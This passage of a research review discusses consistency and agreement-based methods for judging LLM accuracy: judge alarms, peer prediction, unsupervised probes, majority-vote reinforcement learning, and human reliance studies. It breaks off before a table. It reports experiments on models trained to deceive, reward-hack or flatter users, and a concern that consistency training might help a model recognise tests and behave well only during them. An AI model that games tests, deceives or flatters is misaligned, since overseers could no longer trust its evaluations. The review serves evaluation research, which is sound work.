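A user who only wants to know whether a group of models is good enough may not need an error estimate. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes a method that considers every set of scores consistent with the models' answers and raises an alarm if none of them meets the user's standard. The method assumes nothing about how the models' errors are related.

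Suppose two judges mark the same ten claims as true or false. One is lenient and marks eight as true, and the other is strict and marks three as true. The user requires each judge to be right on more than half of the true claims and more than half of the false ones. Nobody knows how many claims are true.

The lenient judge could be right on zero to eight of its acceptances and zero to two of its rejections, which gives 9 × 3 = 27 possible scorings. For example, if seven acceptances and both rejections are right, there are seven true claims, all accepted, and three false claims, two of them rejected, so the judge meets the standard. Only four of the 27 scorings meet it, and in all four at least seven claims are true. (If there are no false claims, the standard applies only to the true ones.) The strict judge has 4 × 8 = 32 possible scorings. Seven of them meet the standard, and in all seven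 at most five claims are true.

Both judges marked the same claims, so the number of true claims must be the same for both. No number lets both judges meet the standard, and the alarm goes off:

| True claims among the ten | Lenient judge can meet the standard | Strict judge can meet the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | No | Yes |
| 6 | No | No |
| 7 to 10 | Yes | No |

The alarm never goes off falsely, because the correct scoring is always among those considered. If both judges met the standard, they would meet it under that scoring, and the alarm would not go off.

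If two judges agree on every answer, they can never set off the alarm, because both would be fully correct under some possible answer key. Judges with the same misconception may therefore pass, however inaccurate they are.

The alarm is also insensitive. For two judges and the standard above, it goes off only if the numbers of claims they accept differ by about half the total. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues give an example with 100 claims, of which one judge accepts 60 and the other 20. If 60 claims are true, the second judge cannot have recognised more than half of them. But if only 30 are true, both judges could meet the standard. The alarm therefore does not go off in this example unless the user already has some idea of how many claims are true.

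In a test from the same paper, three language models graded another model's answers to 281 arithmetic problems. GPT-4 Turbo marked 234 answers as wrong, Claude Haiku 146 and Mistral Large only 27. The alarm went off for the pair of GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large. According to the answer key, Mistral Large had identified 11% of the wrong answers and GPT-4 Turbo 48% of the right ones. The alarm did not go off when Mistral Large was paired with Claude Haiku, even though Mistral Large's grading was the same, because the gap between the two models' totals was too small.

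A user can also find the group's highest possible accuracy by raising the standard until the alarm goes off. Corrada-Emmanuel did this for two graders who compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers and chose the first answer, the second or a tie. One grader called ten ties and the other three. No answer key would let both graders be right more than 46% of the time in every category. Measured against human experts' votes, one grader was right on only one of seven ties, far below that limit.

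These alarms use only each judge's totals. Two judges who each accept five of ten claims, but never the same ones, have identical totals and do not set off the alarm. Comparing their answers claim by claim shows that they disagree on every claim. Exactly one of them is right each time, so at least one of them must be wrong on at least half of the true claims.

An evaluator can treat an official answer key as one more judge. If two models pass together but adding the key sets off the alarm, at least one of the three sets of answers falls short of the standard. The evaluator cannot deduce which one from the answers alone, but GPQA questions often look ambiguous or wrongly marked, so the key is worth checking too.

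### Counting shared contradictions

When two models both accept a claim and its opposite, both have accepted whichever of the two is false. Gorbett and colleagues call the share of opposite pairs in which this happens the consistency floor, because the share of false claims that both models accept cannot be lower than this.

Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of claims, each with one true and one false claim. Both models accept the false claim in ten pairs, and in six of those they both accept the true claim as well. False agreement is 10% and the floor is 6%. Anyone can count the six pairs without knowing which claims are true, because both models accept both claims. In the other four, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a flip. Without the answer, a flip looks the same as a correct verdict.

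The floor holds even if errors are not independent, but only if exactly one claim in each pair is true. If both are true, the floor can include an error that never happened. Gorbett and colleagues could build opposite claims from the structure of their datasets, but in ordinary use a person or another model would have to write them.

The answers alone give a lower bound on false agreement but no useful upper bound. Suppose the two models accept at least one claim in common in 85 of the 100 pairs. In six of these they accept both claims, and in the other 79 they share only one, which may be true or false. False agreement could then be anywhere from 6% to 85%. Gorbett and colleagues prove that more unlabelled data cannot narrow this range without an assumption about which claims are true.

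How much shared error stays hidden depends partly on how an evaluator reads the models' verdicts. The table shows the share of false agreement that the floor missed, combined over all pairs of models:

| Type of claim | Text answers | Text answers, adjusted | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statements | 2% | 22% | 23% |
| Yes-or-no answers about a passage | 26% | 67% | 95% |
| Whether one text implies another | 29% | 70% | 79% |
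| Sentiment of film reviews | 15% | 55% | 66% |

The floor seems to work best for the unadjusted text answers, largely because the models answered yes too often. A model that accepts almost every claim accepts many false claims along with their opposites, so most of its mistakes show up as contradictions. For the adjusted figures, the researchers raised the threshold for a yes until each model accepted as many claims as its probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations. More than half of the shared error then went undetected on three of the four datasets.

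Even more errors stayed hidden with the probes, probably because the researchers had trained them on both claims in each pair. Such training pushes a probe towards opposite verdicts on the two claims, so its mistakes often reverse the whole pair. On the questions about passages, both probes reversed the pair in 73% of the shared errors. With probes trained on only one claim from each pair, the share of errors that stayed hidden on those questions fell from 95% to 80%. The floor is therefore least informative about models that rarely contradict themselves, however many mistakes they share.

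Someone who relies on agreement may care more about what share of the agreed claims is false. With adjusted text answers, the typical share ranged from 8% to 37% across the three harder datasets. The floor implied minimums of only 2% to 11%.

The floor is a total, so it does not show which of the remaining agreed claims are wrong. To find them, Gorbett and colleagues took the claims that two probes both accepted and ranked them by the confidence of the less confident probe. This separated false claims from true ones with an average AUROC of 0.71 for one type of probe and 0.77 for the other. In the least confident tenth of the ranking, 23% of the claims were false, compared with 10% overall. The ranking needs no labels, although the researchers used labels to train the probes.

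### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

Peer prediction gives each answer a score. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser described the method in 2005 as a way to get honest feedback when nobody can check what people report. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied it to language models.

To score one model's answer, a separate evaluator model tries to predict another model's answer to the same question, first without seeing the answer under test and then after reading it. If Aₛ is the answer under test and Aₜ is the other answer, the score is

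log P(Aₜ given Aₛ) − log P(Aₜ),

where P is the evaluator's probability. If reading Aₛ raises the probability of Aₜ from 20% to 40%, the score is log 2, or 0.69. If it lowers the probability to 10%, the score is −0.69. The method repeats this for every pair of models and adds up the scores. The evaluator never has to decide whether an answer is correct.

An honest answer should score well because it contains information about the same facts that the other models' answers depend on. An empty answer scores badly. If every model answered B to every question, the evaluator would predict B from the start, and every score would be zero.

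Qiu and colleagues state a theorem that no model can expect a higher score by lying if the other models are honest and the evaluators report their true probabilities. Game theorists call this a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Other equilibria may exist, but none gives any model a higher expected score. The theorem assumes a shared prior, so all the models and evaluators begin with the same probabilities for every combination of answers. It also assumes that each model then learns only its own answer.

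Models trained on different data will not have exactly the same prior. A second theorem allows their priors to differ within limits, provided that the priors of models and evaluators all come from the same population. Honesty is then approximately the best strategy if there are enough models and evaluators. Neither theorem covers groups of models that coordinate dishonest answers.

### Would a common misconception earn a reward?

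In these theorems, an honest model reports what it believes, which may be false. Suppose models are asked whether goldfish have a three-second memory, and the evaluator considers it equally likely that 80% or 20% of them believe this. Before seeing any answers, the evaluator expects a model to answer yes with 50% probability. After one yes, the probability that the next model answers yes rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. An answer therefore scores log(0.68/0.5) = 0.31 if the other model gives the same answer, and log(0.32/0.5) = −0.45 if it does not.

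If 80% of the models in fact share the misconception, the wrong answer, yes, scores 0.16 on average and the correct answer, no, scores −0.30.

This is compatible with the theorem. A model that arrives at the correct answer, with no other information about its peers, would predict that most of them agree with it, and so that an honest answer will score higher. But a model that has information about how popular the misconception is would score higher by repeating it. If the evaluator had this information too, it would predict 80% yes from the start, and neither answer would change its prediction, so both would score zero.

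A longer answer might do better. Qiu and colleagues argue that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. They scored whole explanations, typically 300 to 1,000 words long. An explanation of the goldfish myth might help an evaluator predict that other models will repeat it, while a bare yes or no would not.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, can sometimes reward a correct minority. It asks each respondent for an answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. An answer scores the logarithm of the ratio between its actual share and the geometric average of its predicted shares, and a second part of the score rewards accurate predictions. Suppose that 80% of respondents believe the goldfish claim and expect 90% to say yes. The other 20% know that the claim is false but popular, and they expect 80% to say yes.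 A yes is less common than predicted and scores −0.09, while a no is more common than predicted and scores 0.55.

This works because the respondents who know the truth also know how common the mistake is, while those who believe the misconception overestimate how many people agree with them. If the believers had expected only 70% to say yes, the misconception would have scored higher. If every model gives the mistaken answer, there is no correct answer to reward.

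### Very small evaluators

Qiu and colleagues mostly tested peer prediction against models that lied, not models that were mistaken. In one experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores over answers with low ones. The evaluator had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth of the model's size. This second round of training restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than using a 7-billion-parameter model as an ordinary judge.

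In other experiments, the method often detected lies better when the evaluator was much smaller than the models under test. Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the evaluator to a juror. A juror who can work out the case alone learns little from a witness, but a weaker juror relies on the testimony, so the witness's honesty matters more.

The advantage of small evaluators was inconsistent. Qiu and colleagues told one copy of a model to be honest and another to deceive, then counted how often the honest copy scored higher. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the honest copy scored higher on 79% of questions with an evaluator of 0.36 billion parameters, 44% with one of 3 billion and 74% with one of 7 billion. Guessing would give 50%. An evaluator's size is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work, and they recommend choosing one by testing candidates on questions with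 known answers.

The share of deceptive participants also mattered. With a 7-billion-parameter evaluator and four participants, deceptive answers scored lower than honest ones when one participant was deceptive, but higher when two or three were. With a 0.36-billion-parameter evaluator, honest answers still scored higher when two participants were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. In another test with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models from different families, smaller evaluators again tended to do better. This suggests that the method can do more than measure similarity to the majority. But a shared misconception is probably harder to detect than these deceptive answers, because models that share it all give the same wrong answer for apparently the same reasons.

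The results by subject are consistent with this. The correlation between peer-prediction scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models' priors differ less in scientific subjects. Popular misconceptions could also help explain the negative correlation, but the researchers did not test for them.

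For single answers, the correlation between peer prediction scores and correctness peaked at 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter evaluator, and was −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Using the larger model as an ordinary judge gave a correlation of 0.24. Peer prediction is therefore better suited to comparing models over many questions than to deciding whether to trust one answer.

### Four methods, one group of models

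The three models with a misconception, whose true accuracy is 72%, show how the methods differ:

| Method | What it delivers | What it assumes | Result for the three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rates | An estimate of each model's accuracy | Independent errors and better-than-chance accuracy | 92% |
| Logical alarm | An alarm or silence | Every question has a correct answer | Silence, even if the user requires 80% |
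| Consistency floor | A lower bound on shared error | Exactly one true claim in each pair | About 20% if they accept both claims in the misleading pairs, near zero if they reverse them |
| Peer prediction | A ranking of answers or models | A shared prior | Probably a high rank for the shared wrong answers |

The alarm does not go off because the majority's answers could be correct, in which case each model would be right about 93% of the time.

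Using two of the methods together can expose a bad estimate. If agreement rates suggest that two models are each wrong about 8% of the time, independent errors would make both wrong on about 0.6% of claims. A consistency floor of 6% on the same kind of claims would show that their errors are far from independent, so the 8% estimate, which assumes independence, would no longer be justified. This could happen in practice. For one type of probe, the floor on film reviews was higher than independent errors would produce in 59 of 78 pairs. But if the models reverse every misleading pair, the floor would not expose the bad estimate.

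A small number of labels would help more. If someone checked 100 randomly chosen answers from one of the three models, the result would usually put its accuracy between about 63% and 81%, which is enough to reject 92%, as thousands of unlabelled answers cannot. Nobody can check forecasts about 2028 yet, and past forecasts can replace them only if the models shared errors on them to about the same extent.

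## Training and selecting models for consistency

Developers can train a model to pass consistency checks, or choose the model that passes them most often. Either practice can change how strongly a pass indicates that an answer is correct.

Suppose a model judges 100 pairs of opposite claims, such as that a museum is open on Mondays and that it is closed. It gets both claims right in 60 pairs, reverses both in 20 and contradicts itself in 20. Training then removes every contradiction, which could happen in two very different ways:

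| | Both right | Both reversed | Contradictions | Passing pairs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 20 | 20 | 75% |
| Training corrects the contradictions | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% |
| Training makes the errors uniform | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% |

After training, the model passes every check in both cases, so its consistency score cannot show which one happened. Even in the good case, the check no longer helps find mistakes. It used to flag 20 pairs that each contained an error, and now it flags none, although 20 pairs are still wrong. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people make it a target.

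### Searching for truth in a model's activations

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used consistency to look for truth inside a model. They turned each question into two statements, one answering yes and one answering no, and recorded the model's activations for both. They then trained a probe to give the statements two numbers between 0 and 1, p⁺ and p⁻, that minimise

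(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of opposite statements should. The second term stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Across six models and ten datasets, the probes were on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' direct answers, although the researchers used no labels to train them.

Truth is only one of many features that satisfy this condition. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of a question also satisfies it. For example, a probe can detect whether a question contains the word "banana" by giving 1 to the yes statement and 0 to the no statement when the word is present, and the reverse when it is absent. Both terms are then zero for every question. When the researchers added either "banana"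 or "shed" at random to film reviews, the probes often detected which word had been added instead of whether the review was positive. When the text mentioned the opinion of a character called Alice, they often detected that opinion instead.

The proof shows that consistency alone cannot identify truth. A simple probe can still find it if truth is the most prominent feature in the activations, which may be why the original method worked as well as it did.

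*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced internal coherence maximisation. This method searches for the set of labels that lets the model best predict each label from all the others, with a penalty for logical contradictions, and then fine-tunes the model on that set. On tests of arithmetic solutions, popular misconceptions and chatbot answers, it worked about as well as training on the correct labels and better than training on labels from paid human annotators.

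False labels can also predict one another, for example if they all follow popular belief. The result on misconceptions suggests that truth was the easier pattern for the model to predict, at least on that test. The method did no better than chance when the intended labels followed a pattern that did not stand out to the model, such as a preference for poems about the sun.

### Rewarding the majority answer

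Other methods train a model on its own majority answers. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls its version test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the same questions it will be tested on, but without the correct answers. The model answers each question 64 times, and the most common answer becomes the label. Answers that match the label earn a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. The method repeats this process as training continues, so the labels can improve.

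The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after training:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

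The gains were large in mathematics and small on GPQA. Training also did more than teach the models to repeat their original majority answers. On another set of competition problems, the smallest Qwen model's single answers after training were more than 20 points more accurate than its majority vote before training. On MATH-500, training the 7B model with majority labels worked almost as well as training it with the correct answers.

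A model may be able to learn from labels that are often wrong because most of the rewards can still be correct. On AIME, the 7B model's majority answer was at first right for only 37% of the questions, yet Zuo and colleagues found that 92% of the rewards were correct. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12, and 17% of the model's answers are 15, 5% are 12 and the rest are various other numbers. The label is then 15, and the various other numbers correctly earn 0, so 78% of the rewards are correct. This is only partly reassuring, because every reward of 1 here goes to a wrong answer.

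Some of the improvement may have little to do with agreement. Before training, the smallest Qwen model solved 26% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36% of the medium ones, so weak mathematical ability cannot explain all of its failures. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, not far below the limit of 3,072, and training cut this to 624, so the model probably learned to finish its answers within the limit. This explanation fits less well for a DeepSeek model that had already trained extensively on reasoning, whose AIME score rose from 52% to 69%.

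### When the majority is wrong

A model's average accuracy can rise during training while it gets worse at many individual problems. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked each problem through training. Across three models and two tests, the models got worse at 21.6% of the problems and learned only 0.7% from scratch. A small Llama model got worse at 54% of the MATH-500 problems, although its average accuracy rose from 44% to 52%. The newer Qwen3-4B got worse at fewer than 1%.

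These counts make the method look somewhat worse than it is. They don't count a problem as learned if the model used to solve it occasionally and now solves it every time. The Llama model's average also rose, so its gains on other problems must have outweighed its losses. But someone who looked only at the average would not know about the losses.

On the MATH-500 problems that the Llama model ended up getting wrong, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes early in training and almost none in the final third. Once a wrong answer wins regularly, training rewards it and it becomes even more common. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle and breaks it by having a tool check the answers, which adds information from outside the model.

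More votes would not correct a model whose most probable answer is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, show that the risk of missing the most probable answer shrinks exponentially with the number of votes. If that answer is wrong, detecting the error generally requires outside supervision.

Lin, Kuai and colleagues found that the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one training step to the next fell before accuracy did, which provides a warning sign without labels. That share also falls when a model settles on the right answer, so they also tracked whether another answer had ever competed with the winner. Their method gives smaller rewards while the majority keeps changing, gives small rewards to strong minority answers, and often skips problems whose once-disputed answer has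 settled. With this method, the share of problems that the Llama model got worse at fell from 60% to 28%, and average accuracy rose by 2 to 5 points across the three models.

### Fine-tuning on charts

Khanbayov and Kurban measured how well a model's agreement across eight drawings of a chart tracks correctness, and also trained a model on its majority answers. They trained it on 250 bar charts, line charts and scatter plots, leaving out pie charts and charts with logarithmic axes. In five runs, the accuracy of the majority answer fell by 4 to 21 percentage points on the chart types used in training and by 10 to 27 points on the others. On the chart types left out of training, the model's answers became more consistent even as they became less accurate.

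In these runs, agreement became a worse guide to correctness only on the chart types where the researchers had trained for it. AUROC fell every time on those types, by 0.01 to 0.12, and rose by 0.01 to 0.10 on the others.

Kaya and colleagues had reported gains on nine benchmarks from a similar method with ordinary images. Poor labels alone do not explain the difference from the mathematics results either, since about 70% of the model's majority answers on charts were right before training, compared with 37% on AIME. The difference may arise because the chart model trained on a fixed set of labels, while the mathematics models voted again throughout training. Or fine-tuning on so few charts may itself have done damage, which a run with correct labels could measure. The experiment used one model and one training set-up, so it shows that this kind of training can fail but not how often.

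### Patching a forecaster

A developer can also remove contradictions without changing the model. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks GPT-4o mini a question and one or more related questions, then adjusts the forecasts to a consistent set chosen using their betting-based measure of incoherence. If the model gives an event 60% and its opposite 50%, the forecaster reports about 55% for the event.

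Patching does not guarantee consistency, even on the relation it uses. If three successive rewordings of a question get 50%, 60% and 70%, the patched forecaster averages neighbouring answers, giving about 55% for the first and 65% for the second. Repeating the patch up to four times reduced the violations further. It helped most with negation, somewhat less with paraphrases and least with the expected-evidence check. A forecaster patched for both negation and paraphrase improved on both.

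It did not reliably improve accuracy or results on other checks. Making a set of forecasts coherent can lower its total Brier penalty but make one forecast worse, as in the recession example, and that forecast may answer the only question the user asked. Changing a forecast from 60% to 55% improves it only if 60% was too high, and the contradiction does not show which of the two forecasts was wrong.

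### Making bad habits consistent

Consistency training can affect a model's behaviour as well as its accuracy. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven training methods on 108 models that they had taught to misbehave. Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) decreased in 63% of runs. Broad misbehaviour that followed training on harmful advice decreased in 72%, and sycophancy decreased in only 25%.

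The sycophantic models had learned to confirm users' correct answers to arithmetic problems, but they also confirmed incorrect ones, such as that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8. One training method has a model answer a plain question, then trains it to answer the same way when the user adds an opinion. If the plain answer is good, this makes the model less susceptible to the user's influence, and earlier researchers had used the method successfully on ordinary models. But the sycophantic models were often sycophantic in their plain answers too, so the method trained them to repeat those answers. Sycophancy rose by an average of 10 percentage points with this method and 19 with a version that matches activations instead of text.

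Africa and Mani suggest that such training suppresses behaviour that varies between situations and strengthens behaviour that stays the same. The sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while the reward hacks varied widely. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Models trained on just one of their own answers, with no selection for consistency, also did less reward hacking, so consistency can't have been the main cause of that improvement. Sycophancy did not rise in these models, which suggests that the selection step caused the rise in the models trained with it. For Llama 3.1, sycophancy rose by an average of 20 points in the base models and hardly at all in the versions already trained to follow instructions.

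### Choosing the more consistent model

A hospital that picks the most consistent of several models also treats consistency as a target, even though it does no training. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 491 concepts. They asked each model to produce something with a given property and then judge whether the result had it. For example, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the correct answer, then answered the rewritten question.

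The researchers compared these scores with how often the models repeated clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. More consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy on medical exam questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, a model whose consistency was 0.1 higher had about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

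This link is based on a comparison of only ten models. Each model was no more prone to mistakes on the concepts it applied more consistently, so the result does not help in deciding which of a model's answers to trust. The link was also considerably weaker without one of the twelve tests, in which a model writes a correct answer with an incomplete justification and then judges it. Mancoridis and Hitzig could not fully separate consistency from a tendency to say yes. A model that approves whatever it has written may look consistent and also overlook missing safety warnings. The result is therefore little reason to avoid consistent models in general, but it is a good reason not to accept a model's approval of its own work as a safety check.

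### The case for training on consistency

In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should train for consistency much more than they do. Standard training scores each answer separately, so it can miss faults that are visible only across several answers. For example, a reply that agrees with one user may look reasonable until another user with the opposite opinion gets the opposite reply. They propose adding an inconsistency penalty, with an adjustable weight, to the usual training objective. They do not want perfectly consistent models, and they acknowledge that consistency training made sycophancy worse in experiments by Africa and Mani.

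One objection is that someone still has to specify which answers should agree. Pres and colleagues reply that recognising a contradiction is usually easier than writing a correct answer, and that language models can do much of this work. Another objection is that a model could avoid contradictions by giving vague or overly cautious answers. Pres and colleagues would prevent this by continuing to reward helpful and specific answers. They do not settle how much ability a model might lose, but argue that a more predictable model could be worth some loss of accuracy where people need to audit its decisions.

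The most speculative objection is that training a model to behave consistently everywhere might lead it to form a stable picture of itself, which could help it recognise tests and behave well only during them. Pres and colleagues recommend testing for this risk, but they expect models that reliably describe their own behaviour to be easier to oversee.

The strongest argument for training models to be consistent is that inconsistency is often a fault in itself. Two patients with the same symptoms should get the same advice, and a model that changes its advice because of an irrelevant remark needs fixing. Adding rewards for specific answers rules out vagueness, but this is a weaker defence where nobody knows the truth, because an answer that is specific, helpful and consistently wrong would earn those rewards too. Penalising such answers requires correct answers from another source, and the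 developer then has to hope that what the model learns carries over to questions without labels.

### Keeping some checks out of training

Developers could train on some checks and keep others for testing. Two small results support this. Judged only on negation and paraphrase, the patched forecaster would have seemed to improve generally, but it did not reliably improve on checks outside the patch or in accuracy. In the chart experiment, agreement became less useful only on the chart types used in training.

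An improvement on a consistency check is also better evidence of progress when the model wasn't trained for that check. In forecasting, for example, a small model committed 15% fewer violations on ten checks after training to make good forecasts. It could not have improved by learning the checks.

A held-back check can still become less reliable if developers use it to choose between versions of a model. Suppose a developer compares 20 equally good versions, and chance alone moves each score by about 2 points. The highest score will typically be almost 4 points above the average, and the developer may mistake this luck for progress. Using a fresh set of questions for the final comparison would avoid the problem.

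Paleka and colleagues suggest drawing checks at random for each question during training, or having a second model invent checks that the first is likely to fail. They tested neither idea. Either method would make it harder for a model to learn the peculiarities of a few checks, but a false belief consistent with everything else the model says would still go undetected.

Developers can tell whether training has damaged a check by using labelled questions to measure the share of wrong answers that pass before and after training. In the earlier example with 1,000 answers, a pass multiplied the odds that an answer was right by 1.58. If training raised the share of wrong answers that pass from 60% to 90%, the multiplier would drop to 1.06, and the check would be almost worthless even though more answers passed it.

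## How people respond to consistent and inconsistent answers

A check that multiplies the odds of a right answer by 1.58 helps a user only if the user's trust changes by roughly that much. A user who ignores the result gains nothing, and one who treats a pass as proof may do worse than without the check. Some researchers ask people how much they trust a system. Others record which answers people accept and how often their final decisions are right. The second method is more informative because people can trust a system more without making better decisions.

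### Contradictions inside an answer

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer three questions each. When ChatGPT's first answer was right, people ended up agreeing with it in 33 of 34 cases. When it was wrong, they still agreed in 9 of 13. Some participants noticed inconsistencies and pursued them. One was trying to find out whether Tesla's first car came out before Dropbox was founded, and saw ChatGPT date the car to 2008 and later to 2006. After three more rounds of questions, they got the right answer.

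The participants then tried the same questions again with follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or telling ChatGPT that it was wrong. They changed only 3 of 47 answers, all from wrong to right, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. One reason they gave for feeling more confident was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer.

In the main experiment, 308 people answered eight difficult questions with two options each. They had help from an invented AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time, and nobody told them which answers were right. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer came with an explanation and with links to sources:

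| What Theta provided | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 68% |
| All three | 80% | 77% |

People often accepted wrong answers more readily than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made both right and wrong answers more persuasive, whereas sources alone helped people tell them apart.

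Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People accepted 83% of the wrong answers when the explanation was consistent and 70% when it was contradictory. Without any explanation, the figure works out at 73%. A contradiction therefore roughly cancelled the explanation's persuasive effect, but most people still accepted the answer.

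The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, and the wrong answers to those questions may have been less tempting anyway. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted itself, so the experiment cannot show whether people would also have rejected right answers with contradictory explanations. They might have had little reason to, since an answer can be right even if one figure in its explanation is wrong.

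### Ten answers to the same question

Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, showed 19 people at a university either one GPT-4 answer to a question or ten answers, with similar sentences highlighted in one version of the ten. They found no significant effect on questionnaire ratings of trust, workload or how human the system seemed, but with so few people they could have detected only a large effect. The study did not record decisions, so it cannot show whether seeing ten answers helps people make better ones.

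In the interviews, one participant thought that the overlap between the ten answers made the system seem "pretty reliable". Another, who had asked whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, noticed that the answers differed in structure and focus, but said that if the main answer was always the same, "I wouldn't even check Google". It is sensible to ignore such differences but riskier to skip the check, given that GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA questions where at least 80% of its answers matched.

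One question in the study was a puzzle about which of three women could have an elder brother. Keira is the oldest child in her family, while Clarissa and Olive are the youngest in theirs. Keira and Clarissa have brothers, and Olive has a sister. The answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten GPT-4 answers printed in the paper open with Keira as the answer, so a majority vote would have been wrong. Someone reading the reasoning could have noticed the mistake, because several of the eight also include the deduction that Keira's brother must be younger. One participant concluded from the differing answers that the system "has no idea what it's talking about", which was fair for this puzzle.

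Other participants saw varied answers as a good sign. One thought the differing answers about who invented the lightbulb showed wide knowledge. Another, who had asked for advice on work-life balance, liked having more answers because "I can always find some information that I really approve of". Picking the answer one likes does little harm when the choice is between exercise and a digital detox, but on a factual question it would let users find support for whatever they already believed.

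### A second opinion

*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports experiments in which people decided whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with help from a model that was right on 15 of them. Some also saw a second opinion on every review. In the first experiment, with 428 people, second opinions led participants to accept fewer of the model's wrong answers but also fewer of its right ones, and did not significantly change their accuracy. A second opinion that disagreed with the model made people less likely to accept the model's answer, whether or not it was right, but one that agreed did not make them more likely to accept it.

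In the second experiment, with 516 people, all the second opinions came from crowd workers, but the researchers told some participants that the opinions came from another AI model and others that they came from a person. The label made no significant difference. In two of the four groups with second opinions, participants were significantly less accurate than those who saw only the model's answers.

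Some of these second opinions deserved little attention. One set came from workers who agreed with the model on only six of the 20 reviews (30%). At most, these workers were right on those six and on the five reviews that the model got wrong. That makes 11 of 20 (55%), barely better than a coin toss. Yet in the first experiment, these opinions reduced people's reliance on the model the most.

Frequent disagreement also made people spend longer on each review, but most participants cannot have read the reviews in full. The median participant finished the entire first experiment in 176 seconds, which leaves less than nine seconds for each review of nearly 300 words. The results may therefore describe people who skim and rely on advice better than people who weigh advice against the evidence.

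A third experiment, with 336 people, offered second opinions only on request. Participants who asked for at least one accepted fewer wrong answers than comparable people who had no second opinions, and they did not reject more right ones. This happened only when the second opinions mostly agreed with the model. People who ask for advice may also differ from others in ways the comparison did not account for.

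Checking a source can help more than another opinion, but it takes time. In the experiment with Theta, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 37% of the time if they had opened a source, and 24% of the time if they had sources but didn't open one. Across all answers with sources, participants spent 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened one and 1.1 minutes when they didn't. Participants chose whether to open sources, so the sources may not explain the whole difference in accuracy.

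### Panels of three and five advisers

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested how people use advice from one, three or five AIs. Participants in Japan predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater would want to meet a partner again. For each of 50 cases, they gave a first answer, read the advice and then gave a final answer. The advisers were simple decision trees, each right on exactly 70% of the cases, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations.

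With three advisers instead of one, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task and from about 64% to 68% on the dating task, but did not change significantly on the reoffending task. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task. The gains with three advisers are small but real, since they come from direct measurements of decisions.

The next table covers cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the majority of a three-adviser panel. It shows how often the participant switched to the panel's answer:

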